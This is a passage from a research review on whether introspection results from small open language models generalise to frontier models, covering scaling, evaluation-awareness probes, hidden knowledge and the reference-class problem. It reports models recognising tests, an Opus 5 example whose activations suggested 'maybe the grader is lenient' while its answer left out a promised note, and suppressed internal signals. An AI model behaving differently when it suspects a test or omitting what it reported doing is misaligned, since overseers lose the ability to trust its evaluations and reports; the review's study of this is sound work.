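Huang and colleagues begin with the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size. With unlimited data, the part of the loss that a model could in principle remove falls roughly as N^−0.46, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times smaller would be left with about 2.9 times as much of this loss. The larger model can reach a lower loss than that with a limited amount of data, so the smaller model would never catch up, however much data it had. They note that the law may not hold at such extremes and use it only to motivate their experiments.

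To find out what the small model misses, they trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks. A network with room for N features ends up keeping the N most useful ones, where

usefulness = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters to that task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and in each task the first feature has a weight of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and the fourth 1/16. Multiplying each weight by the task's share of the data gives the common task's features scores of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature scores 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task, and the rare task gets one only if there is room for a fifth. More data doesn't help, because it leaves the proportions unchanged.

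Small networks start learning the rare task each time they see it, but updates from common tasks then overwrite what they learned. Huang and colleagues showed this by presenting the same number of rare examples in larger batches, spaced further apart. Between batches, the wide networks kept most of what they had learned, while the narrow ones lost it and had to start again.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition, to ordinary training text at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. When the examples were rarer, only the larger models learned the tasks well enough to handle new ones. The smaller models' internal representations contained fewer of the features the tasks require, so this isn't a case of an ability being present but hidden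 by the output probabilities.

Even so, this kind of absence depends on the training data. The small networks in Huang and colleagues' simple experiments could have learned each task on its own, and the researchers suggest making a task more frequent in the data as an alternative to building a larger model. They also accept that post-training can give small models abilities they failed to learn from the original data. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters.

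Depth sets a stricter limit. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve, and that minimum depends on the problem's difficulty. If a model has too few layers for a task, no scoring method or extra data would reveal the ability.

It is unclear how far either limit applies to injected thoughts. Training on ordinary text almost never rewards a model for noticing a change to its own activations, so detection isn't simply a rare task in the training data. Detection appeared in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo only after preference training. It may still rely on internal features that small models never form. If so, the minimum size for locating an injection must be low, because an untrained 3B model can do it. The minimum for naming a concept freely could be much higher,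 and the evidence from small models rules out much less there.

### When larger models do worse

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, unlike in the examples so far. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) presents 11 datasets of such tasks, collected through a public contest. In an earlier test of popular misconceptions, TruthfulQA, larger models were more likely to repeat the misconceptions. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) describes both the test and the contest.

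Some of these declines reversed in larger models. The contest's results came from models with up to 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and five times the training compute, and found that only four of the 11 tasks still got worse with scale. On others, performance fell and then recovered. They attribute this to an easier, misleading task within each of these tasks, which medium-sized models are good enough to do but only the largest can ignore.

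Part of a decline can also come from how the model answers. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 comparisons in which a smaller vision-language model had beaten a larger one. When both models reasoned step by step before answering, the larger ones recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost. The smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 comparisons, and the larger model took the lead in 101.

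Choosing test problems by their results can exaggerate such effects. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports scores on 115 problems, chosen from 1,485 because small models did better on them than large ones. Models with up to 10 billion parameters scored 66.1% on these problems, against 41.5% for models with 70 billion or more.

When a model is asked to report injected thoughts, the misleading task could be to repeat what people and developers usually say about AI, that it has no inner states to report. A larger model might learn to do this more consistently, so its written reports would get worse even as its hidden signal grew. Nobody has clearly observed such a decline, and the Claude models Lindsey tested differed too much in post-training to show a trend.

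### What a single small model can tell us

A result from one small model is a single point on a curve, and its meaning for larger models depends on the curve's shape.

| Shape of the curve | If the small model succeeds | If the small model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Larger models probably do at least as well | Larger models may still succeed, and a weak signal may be hidden |
| Threshold | The threshold is below this size, at least for this training recipe | The threshold may be higher, or the training may be at fault |
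| Reversal | Larger models may do worse, at least in their written answers | Larger models may do better or worse |

If a capability grows steadily with model size, a success in one small model is useful evidence but doesn't show how fast the capability grows. If a 32-billion-parameter model detects 20% of injections, a model ten times larger might detect 25% or 90%. Estimating the growth rate requires at least two models of different sizes with the same training. The Llama and Gemma series come close to that for locating injections, but even their largest models are far below the frontier. Qwen3-235B detected more injections than Gemma 3 27B under several prompts, but the two models were trained differently.

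If an ability appears only above some threshold size, a small model's success is more informative than its failure. A frontier model is almost certainly larger than any small model that succeeds, so it should have the ability too, unless its training removed or hid it. A failure is harder to interpret, because researchers have moved several apparent thresholds by changing the scoring, the format or the training.

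If a trend reverses as models grow, small models are weaker evidence about large ones. But a genuine success in a small model still refutes the hypothesis that only frontier models have the capability. It also matters whether a result measures the internal signal or the written answers. The 32B Qwen model's hidden rise in "yes" measures the internal signal, which may keep rising with model size while the trend in written answers stays flat or falls.

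## How have other findings of hidden ability held up?

Researchers have claimed to find hidden abilities before, in language models and in people. If such findings usually hold up when retested and carry over to larger models, there is more reason to believe a new one before anyone retests it.

The closest parallel to concept injection is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers have looked for it inside open models of many sizes, and developers have looked for it in frontier models.

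### Recognising a test: the probe studies

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, showed Llama-3.3-70B questions such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They took the average difference between the activations on the two answers as a direction and used it as a probe. The probe scores a prompt by how far its activations point along that direction.

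On 400 labelled prompts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. A random direction reached 0.517, and a classifier that used only the prompt's length reached 0.584. Across four sets of deception tests, the probe also classified 37% to 100% of the prompts as tests.

There was less evidence that the model used this information. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83% of it.

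Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the signal grows with model size as a power law, which would allow forecasts for larger models. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because these did not fit the trend, and cited earlier reports that Qwen had been trained on benchmark data.

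Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, retested the claim on more sizes of each model family, including Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. Random guessing would score 0.5 in the first results column and 50% in the second, but the two scales are not otherwise comparable.

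| Model | Probe (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |

Qwen 3B looks like a clear case of masked capability, because its internal signal is strong but its answers are no better than chance. In Gemma, however, both the internal signal and the accuracy of the answers fall as the models get larger, and the smallest Gemma answers more accurately than any other model tested. The 1B Llama has the strongest probe result, though only 60% of its answers were usable.

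### How much the wording matters

The trends conflict partly because researchers have to choose prompts to build the probe. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and built a probe from each of the 36 combinations. He applied every probe to the same four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

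The signal grew with model size under 21 combinations of test announcement and description of ordinary use, and shrank under 15. The correlation between signal and size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. Changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given wording was similar when Noël split the test items in half. Trends of both signs also appeared in a Qwen3 series with six sizes. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the score.

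The usual score is also easy to inflate. Researchers compute it as

score = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers

Taking the best score from several dozen layers gives even a meaningless direction a score above zero. To measure this effect, Noël randomly swapped "test" and "ordinary" within the pairs that define Manek's probes, which makes the probes meaningless. The scrambled probes reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four Qwen models. For Qwen 7B, the published score of 0.190 was lower than the scrambled average under both prompt formats that Noël tried.

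The result from Chaudhary and colleagues held up better. Correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered their correlation with model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not run the scrambled test on their models. That test would have required their prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Another difficulty is that test prompts look different from ordinary ones. In the standard set of 400 prompts, the tests are multiple-choice questions and the rest are real user requests. Noël found that a simple classifier that counts words tells them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Nguyen and colleagues had ruled out length and special characters as explanations, but those were much weaker controls than word counts.

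Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined whether a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B detects a prompt's purpose or only its format. She trained the probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, then gave it ordinary requests rewritten in a benchmark format. It labelled 94.5% of these requests as tests, but none of the conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark.

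When she trained the probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, its error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational test prompts. So the model's activations may contain information about more than format. But those conversational prompts all came from one dataset, so the new probe could have learned to recognise that dataset's style.

The simple claim that activations differ between typical tests and typical requests still holds after these retests. But the retests remove most of the support for the idea that this difference shows the model knows it is being tested, and they make the trend with model size very uncertain.

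### Recognising a test: what models say

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal signal with what six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters wrote. In each model, the best layer separated tests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to look for signs of awareness in each model's 3,000 answers to prompts from an honesty test. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

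The probe did not predict which answers would contain such signs. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than the best result from a random direction. Yet adding the probe's direction to the activations during generation made the models mention testing more often, so the direction can affect what a model writes even though its natural variation explains very little of the difference between answers.

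This finding differs from concept injection, where Qwen answered "no" to a direct question. Here, nobody asked the model whether it recognised a test, so not mentioning one doesn't count as a denial.

Frontier models are good at telling tests from real use when asked to. According to Devbunova, Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could classify transcripts as one or the other with an AUROC of about 0.83, against about 0.92 for people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Without being prompted to, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs. When asked to compare pairs of examples and tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same prompts.

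Frontier models have this ability, and newer ones seem to have more of it. Asking a model a question is enough to reveal it, though the institute warns that its tests also involve higher stakes than ordinary work, which makes them easier to recognize as tests.

How often models mention, unprompted, that they may be being tested varies a lot between models and tests. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts reasoning about how an answer will be graded in a separate category, "verbalized metagaming".

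### Recognition that frontier models leave unstated

Anthropic has also looked for things its models recognize but don't say. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool with two parts. One translates an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text has probably captured much of what the original contained.

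The tool found signs of awareness in test transcripts even when the model almost never mentioned a test. It found them in less than 1% of real conversations. Noqta (2026), a technology news site, gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 16% on tasks involving destructive code and 26% on coding benchmarks. The signs are therefore at least 16 times as common in the destructive-code tasks as in real conversations. If the rate in real conversations is the false-alarm rate, that would be strong evidence of awareness. But coding tests differ from ordinary conversations in subject and format as well as purpose, so the comparison has the same weakness that Devbunova found in the open-model studies.

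One example from the Opus 5 system card is harder to explain by format. The model had to audit expenses, and the prompt did not mention grading. Opus 5 noticed that two rules would count one receipt twice, and wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool translated the model's activations as "maybe the grader is lenient". The final answer included both charges but did not note the overlap. Anthropic took such examples mainly from transcripts its monitoring had flagged as concerning, and from an early version of the model, so they don't show how often this happens.

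Some evidence also suggests that the internal state affects behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. But the same representations may help the model recognise misuse. If so, suppressing them would increase cooperation with misuse even if suspecting a test does not itself make the model behave better.

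### Facts that a model does not state

A model can also store a fact that it fails to give as an answer. Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out* (2025), defined how well a model knows the answer to a question by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The measure is the percentage of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs, so if the correct answer scores higher in five of them, the result is 83%. The researchers computed this percentage once from the model's output probabilities and once from a probe trained to judge answers from the model's activations. Knowledge counts as hidden when the probe's percentage is higher.

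In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal figure was on average about 40% higher than the external one. For some questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

Here too, part of the gap may come from training the probe on labelled examples. The models were also too close in size to show a trend.

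The closest evidence from frontier models concerns doubt rather than hidden answers. Anthropic used its tool to find cases in which Opus 5 made up a fact while its activations represented the content as made up. The system card also reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This doesn't confirm the result from the small models, because a model can represent its answer as made up without knowing the right one. But it does suggest that frontier models' written answers can also leave out relevant information.

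### Reasoning without written steps

Most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. The ability to work out an answer without writing these steps is a different kind of case, because it seems to be much stronger in recent frontier models.

Some planning happens without written steps. Anthropic's tool shows Claude Opus 4.6 choosing "rabbit" as the rhyme for a couplet before it reaches the end of the line. Combining facts is a harder test. To name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. If it must answer immediately, its earlier layers have to find the number so that later layers can use it.

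Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60% of such two-fact questions and about 34% of three-fact ones. GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, answered about 10% and 4% correctly.

Someone who studied only older models would have concluded that this ability was almost absent, and may have been right about those models. The limit on depth described earlier is a reason to expect some abilities like this to be truly absent. But the generations compared differ in training as well as size, and 10% is not zero, so the comparison is better evidence for rapid growth than for a strict boundary at the frontier.

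### Patients who cannot respond

Medicine has a longer record with hidden abilities. Some people with severe brain injuries do not respond to commands, and doctors have to decide whether they are aware. In 2006, Owen and colleagues asked a young woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. A brain scanner showed different activity for each task, similar to that of healthy volunteers, according to the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*.

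The finding held up in larger studies. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* reports that the first of these put the rate at about 10% of patients with unresponsive wakefulness, the current name for the vegetative state. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien and colleagues (2024) then examined 353 adults at six centres with brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, or both. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the later study included other diagnoses and another method.

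The same study tested 112 patients who did respond visibly. Only 43 of them (38%) showed a response on the hidden measure, so the test missed 62% of the people who could follow commands. This allows a rough correction:

share able to respond = (share detected − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of able patients that the test detects, and f is how often it reports a response from someone who cannot follow commands. If s is 38% and f is zero, about 65% of the unresponsive patients could have followed the commands. If f is 5%, about 60% could have.

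Both figures depend on the doubtful assumption that the test works equally well in the two groups. The patients were also a convenience sample, chosen because the centres could easily recruit them. The true share could be far from 60%, but a negative result on this test is still weak evidence that a patient lacks the ability.

Studies of language models rarely check how often a measure of hidden ability, such as a probe, fails on models that openly show the ability. In Manek's results, for example, Gemma 2 2B was the best at recognising tests when asked, but it scored lower on the probe than two Qwen models whose answers were no better than chance.

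In the patient studies, evidence of understanding also requires more than a readable signal. Some patients' brains process speech but show no sign that the patients are following instructions, and doctors treat this as a separate condition. Imagining tennis on command, and then following a different command, is better evidence of understanding than a brain response to sound.

### Infants who look in the right place

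Research on infants offers a less encouraging precedent. In a false-belief task, someone leaves a toy in one place and another person moves it while she is away. Children usually cannot say where she will search for it until they are about four. But when researchers measured where much younger children looked, those children seemed to have an understanding they could not yet express.

*Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes an influential experiment in which 15-month-olds looked longer when the person searched in the toy's new location, as if this surprised them. Critics accepted that the infants might be predicting her behaviour, but argued that they could do so without understanding beliefs. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds also looked ahead to where a mistaken person would search.

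Other researchers struggled to repeat that result. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018) describes two failed attempts with two- and three-year-olds. In the second, the children showed no preference on some measures of gaze and a preference for the wrong door on others.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, then tested 160 toddlers. Two of the original researchers took part, and the team followed the original films and procedure as closely as possible. Only about half the children looked to the right place, even in trials where they did not have to consider anyone's beliefs.

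If children don't look ahead even when the prediction is easy, the method can't reveal whether they understand false beliefs. The retest therefore undermines the original evidence without showing that two-year-olds lack the ability. The results on 15-month-olds were based on surprise instead of anticipation, so the retest doesn't automatically undermine them.

Noël's study of probes resembles this case. The hidden measure seemed to reveal an ability, but later work showed that its results depended heavily on the test setup. Concept injection has already passed some checks of this kind, such as the comparison with random noise, but few teams have repeated any one version of the experiment.

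### Why these cases give no success rate

These findings can't all be classed as having held up or failed, so we can't use the share that held up as a prior. Frontier models can recognise tests, for instance, but the claim that this ability grows predictably with size has not held up well. The finding of hidden factual knowledge comes from models in a narrow range of sizes, so we can't judge whether it carries over to other sizes.

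The record also includes only five cases, which are well known partly because their results were striking. Researchers who look for a hidden ability and find nothing are less likely to publish, which would make the record look better than it is. The infant studies are famous partly because they failed to replicate, which would make it look worse. Even if the five cases were a random sample and four had clearly succeeded, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 28% to 99%.

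## Which models tell us about a frontier model?

In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, was to live to sixty-one. An insurer could look up what share of fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long, or what share of people with tuberculosis do. The two rates would differ greatly, and both could be accurate. Smith belongs to both groups and to countless others.

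Any forecast about a frontier model that relies on the record of other models faces what philosophers call the reference-class problem. A frontier model is a very large network, the work of a particular company, and the result of a particular kind of post-training, and each description groups it with different models.

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that means fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, if the insurer has records of enough such men. If the insurer has records for Englishmen and for tuberculosis patients but none for Englishmen with tuberculosis, the advice doesn't determine which class to use, because neither contains the other. Narrower classes also contain fewer cases, and the narrowest class for a new frontier model contains only that model, which has no record yet.

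Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects other informative accounts of probability besides those that define it as a frequency, including some that treat it as a degree of belief. He suggested that every probability is relative to some condition. The probability that a model detects injections given that it is a Qwen model can then differ from the probability given that it has 70 billion parameters, without either being wrong. Hájek conceded that this leaves open which probability to act on.

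*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A question about one new frontier model is an individual case.

### Six ways to draw the class

The choice of model can reverse the effect of a prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested three open models with the same prompts, and the document on introspection improved detection in the two Qwen models but worsened it in Llama.

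Suppose someone wants to forecast how well a frontier model would detect injections, with and without the document, when the prompt describes the injection accurately. The percentages below are balanced accuracy, so guessing scores 50%.

| Class drawn by | What its members did | Forecast for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The 32B model went from 50% to 70% with the document. The two models near 70B averaged 65% without it and 63% with it | Better than a small model by default, with no gain from the document |
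| Training compute | All three models fall in one class, which averaged 60% without the document and 65% with it | A small gain from the document |
| General capability | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of nine Claude models, and the others followed no clear order | At least as good as Opus 4.1, with low confidence |
| Model family | The two Qwen models gained 20 and 34 points, and Llama lost 37 | A large gain for a frontier Qwen, a large loss for a frontier Llama |
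| Post-training | Some Claude variants trained to refuse less detected more, while others raised many false alarms | Depends on how firmly the developer trained the model to deny inner states |
| Test protocol | Without the document, only Llama scored well above chance. With it, only the Qwen models did | Impossible to give without naming the prompt |

Parameter count is a poor guide here. Llama-70B and Qwen-72B are almost the same size, but their scores with the document differ by 51 points. The total can also be misleading, since Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 32B model.

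A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token of training text. Alibaba reported about 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, with a further 5.5 trillion for the Coder models, and Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3. That gives roughly 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations for the 32B Qwen Coder, 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Llama and 7.8 × 10²⁴ for the 72B Qwen. These estimates are close enough to put all three models in the same compute class. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so it is hard to say how far outside this class a frontier model lies.

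Whether less capable models tell us about a frontier model's introspection depends on the task. Only the two most capable Claude models Lindsey tested stood out at detecting injected thoughts. In a different experiment, he told the same models to think about an unrelated word while writing a given sentence, then measured how strongly their activations represented that word. All of them represented it more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, whatever their general capability.

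Even for a single model, the result depends partly on the prompt. The well-known figure of 20% for Opus 4.1 comes from a prompt that explained what might happen to the model. Lindsey also asked it "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. It answered "yes" in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one, but only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

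Which class of models to use depends on what one wants to forecast. For predicting how a model will answer a given prompt, results from the three open models suggest that family matters more than size. Family partly reflects post-training here, because models from one developer tend to be post-trained in similar ways.

### Labels that move

The models considered "frontier" change every few months. When the European Union published a code of practice for advanced AI in July 2025, a statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents* listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Lindsey's best results come from Claude 4 Opus and its successor, Opus 4.1. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, so the main evidence about frontier models now comes from models that are no longer at the frontier.

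If "frontier" always means the newest models, the frontier-only hypothesis is false, because Opus 4 is now below the frontier and can detect injections. To be worth testing, the hypothesis needs a fixed threshold that later releases can't change, such as "no model less capable than Opus 4 can detect injected concepts". The results from the 32B Qwen count against that version.

People who ask about frontier models usually care about the newest ones, and Opus 4 is also only a stand-in for those. It is probably a better stand-in than Qwen for a later Claude model, because the same company makes both Claude models and may have post-trained them similarly. That advantage mostly disappears for a model from OpenAI or Google.

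What counts as "small" also changes over time. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was a frontier model in 2020. The 32B Qwen is far more capable on most tests, yet it counts as small. A threshold measured in parameters in one year is therefore a poor guide to the threshold a few years later.

### The extrapolator's circle

Choosing a good reference class requires knowing which similarities matter for the ability in question. The philosopher Daniel Steel described why this is hard in *Across the Boundaries*, a book about how scientists apply findings from one population to another. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* and illustrates the problem with chemical tests on rats. Scientists use rats because they can't ethically run the experiment on people. To know that rats are a good guide, they would need to know that the chemical acts the same way in people, but if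 they knew that, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

Researchers study Qwen because they can't edit Claude's activations. But to know whether Qwen is a good guide to Claude, they would need to know how Claude responds to such edits. Steel calls this kind of problem the extrapolator's circle.

One approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least, because we don't know about the differences that would count against it. This objection is especially strong for closed models. An outsider may know of no relevant difference between Qwen and Claude mainly because Anthropic hasn't published the details.

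Steel's preferred method is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the animal, then compare the species only at the steps where an important difference is likely. His main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that were found to cause cancer in rats but not in mice. The first stage of metabolism was similar in rats, mice and humans. At the second stage, mice broke the poison down very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without exposing people to the poison.

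More of the toxin attached to DNA in human cells than in rats, so the effect in rats might be a lower bound for the effect in people. Trott cautions that some of the difference could come from testing the human cells in a dish and the rat cells in living rats.

The method works only if a difference at a hidden step shows up at a later step that researchers can observe. With a masked capability, it may not. A closed model that detects an injection but suppresses the signal writes "no", and so does a model that detects nothing. Outsiders can observe only the written answer, so they can't tell these two models apart. Comparing the late layers, just before any suppression, would be much more useful, but only Anthropic can do this for Claude.

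Lindsey's published results allow a few comparisons. Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal". The 32B Qwen was also good at picking "truth" from the list and bad at picking "cats" and "bread", although it did badly on "creativity" too. When the helpful-only version of Opus 4 falsely reported an injection, it most often named "apple" and "elephant". "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

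So Claude may fall back on the same sort of stock noun as the open models when it can't identify the injected concept. But any model trained on enough English might do this, so this resemblance in naming is little evidence that Claude detects injections in the same way as the open models.

### What carries over

A finding can also carry over from one model to another in some respects but not others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers who study the internal workings of models have no clear principles for choosing a representative sample of models. He suggests comparing models along several dimensions. For example, two models may both contain a component that does a certain job, but the component may sit at a different depth in each, form at a different point in training, connect to different parts of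 the network, or occupy a different region of weight space.

Trott studied attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine different random starting points. The heads formed at a similar time in all of them, after about 2 billion tokens of training text. Their positions within the model varied more, especially between models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared earlier in training and ended up attending more strongly to the preceding token.

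These models were all trained on the same data and had closely related designs, so they are about the easiest population for generalizing from one model to another. Even so, a component's presence in one model was a better guide to its presence in another than to its location there.

Some of the injection results also carry over between models, and others don't. Information about the injected concept peaks at layer 62 of 64 in the 32B Qwen and at layer 78 of 80 in both larger models, which is almost the same relative depth. The signal then weakens in the final layers of all three models, and Lederman and Mahowald also found late suppression in their two very large open models. The document's effect on introspection doesn't carry over, because it changes direction between model families.

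A forecast that a frontier model's late layers will show more than its answers do therefore has better support than a forecast of what it will answer under a particular prompt. The support is still narrow, because all five models are Qwens or Llamas.

### How researchers chose the models and settings

None of these studies drew its models at random. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues picked the 32B Qwen because it performed well for an open model and was small enough for many experiments. Those are sensible reasons, but a model chosen for convenience may not be typical. The studies were also limited to models with accessible weights. Companies that publish weights may train their models differently from those that don't, and a difference in how firmly they teach models to deny inner states would matter a great deal here.

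The barrier also prevents a clean comparison, because researchers outside Anthropic can't run the Qwen test on Claude, though they have run versions of Lindsey's test on open models.

Researchers also choose the injection settings for each model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts at strength 20 in the 32B Qwen, 10 in the 72B Qwen and 2.5 in Llama. Lindsey compared Claude models at whichever layer and strength worked best for each. This tuning makes sense because an injection that barely affects one model can make another incoherent. But the resulting scores come from well-tuned experiments, so anyone who tests a new model with an old model's settings should expect a lower score.

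Some of the search never appears in a paper. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that their project used about 600 hours of GPU time (on the specialised chips that run such models), and that the final experiments took roughly 20% of it. The rest went on preliminary work, redesigned prompts and runs that they left out. That is normal for research of this kind, and they deserve credit for giving the figure, but readers can't tell how many variations failed.

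Detection may also depend on what is injected. In an exploratory test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a direction taken from a version of the model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, instead of a concept. This raised "yes" by only 2 points on average when they asked about introspection, but by 16.6 points on questions with no settled answer. They do not count this as detection. A model's success at detecting "truth" and "programming" is therefore weak evidence that it would notice other kinds of interference.

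Selection affects some claims more than others. Suppose two of 20 open models can detect injections, and researchers test one model after another until one succeeds, then publish a paper about that model alone. If the result is genuine, it shows that a small model can have the ability and so contradicts the frontier-only hypothesis, however many models they tried first, although trying many makes a false positive more likely. But anyone who used the published record to estimate how many models have the ability would see one success in one attempt, when the true rate is 10%.

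Surveys that report every model they test, such as Sridharan's comparison of 14 open models, are less exposed to this.

### Partial pooling

A forecaster doesn't have to pick a single class. One could lump all models together, which ignores the differences between families, or treat every family separately, which leaves nothing to go on for a new one. Statisticians often use a compromise called partial pooling. It assumes that each family has its own rate and that these rates are scattered around a shared average. The estimate for a family is then

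estimate = w × (family's own result) + (1 − w) × (shared average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how widely the true rates differ between families, and s is the uncertainty in the family's own result. The more data a family has, the closer its weight w is to 1, and the less its estimate is pulled from its own result towards the average.

As an invented example, suppose that families detect 30% of injections on average and that τ is 20 points.

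| Family | Its own result | Uncertainty (s) | Weight (w) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models tested | 70% | 10 points | 0.8 | 62% |
| One small test | 70% | 40 points | 0.2 | 38% |
| No models tested | none | none | 0 | 30% |

The first two families had the same result, but their estimates differ by 24 points because one result is much more reliable. The best estimate for the untested family is the average, but its true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

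The document's effect on introspection is an example. The two Qwen models gained 27 points on average, and their gains differed by 14. The Llama result was 64 points below the Qwen average. Families therefore seem to vary much more than models within a family, so a forecast for another Qwen model should stay close to the Qwen average. For an untested family, the forecast would be the midpoint of the two families, a loss of 5 points. That forecast is almost worthless for Claude, because a standard calculation puts its uncertainty at about 55 points in either direction, and two families are too few to estimate even the uncertainty well.

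In the same experiments, Qwen and Llama models both scored well above chance with some prompts that described an intervention. The 32B Qwen reached 84% when the prompt included the document and falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model. The 72B Qwen reached 96.6% with the same false description and the lyrical text about attention, and Llama reached 75.2% with the accurate description alone. Because the two families agree on this result, there is more reason to expect that some prompt would work for another family too. However, these are the best results from many prompts, and nobody could have predicted which prompt would work best for each model.

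Partial pooling does not remove the reference-class problem, because it assumes that the frontier family comes from the same distribution as the families already tested. If frontier developers train their models in ways that no open developer does, that assumption fails, and we could not detect this from data on open models, however much we had.

### Observational scaling laws

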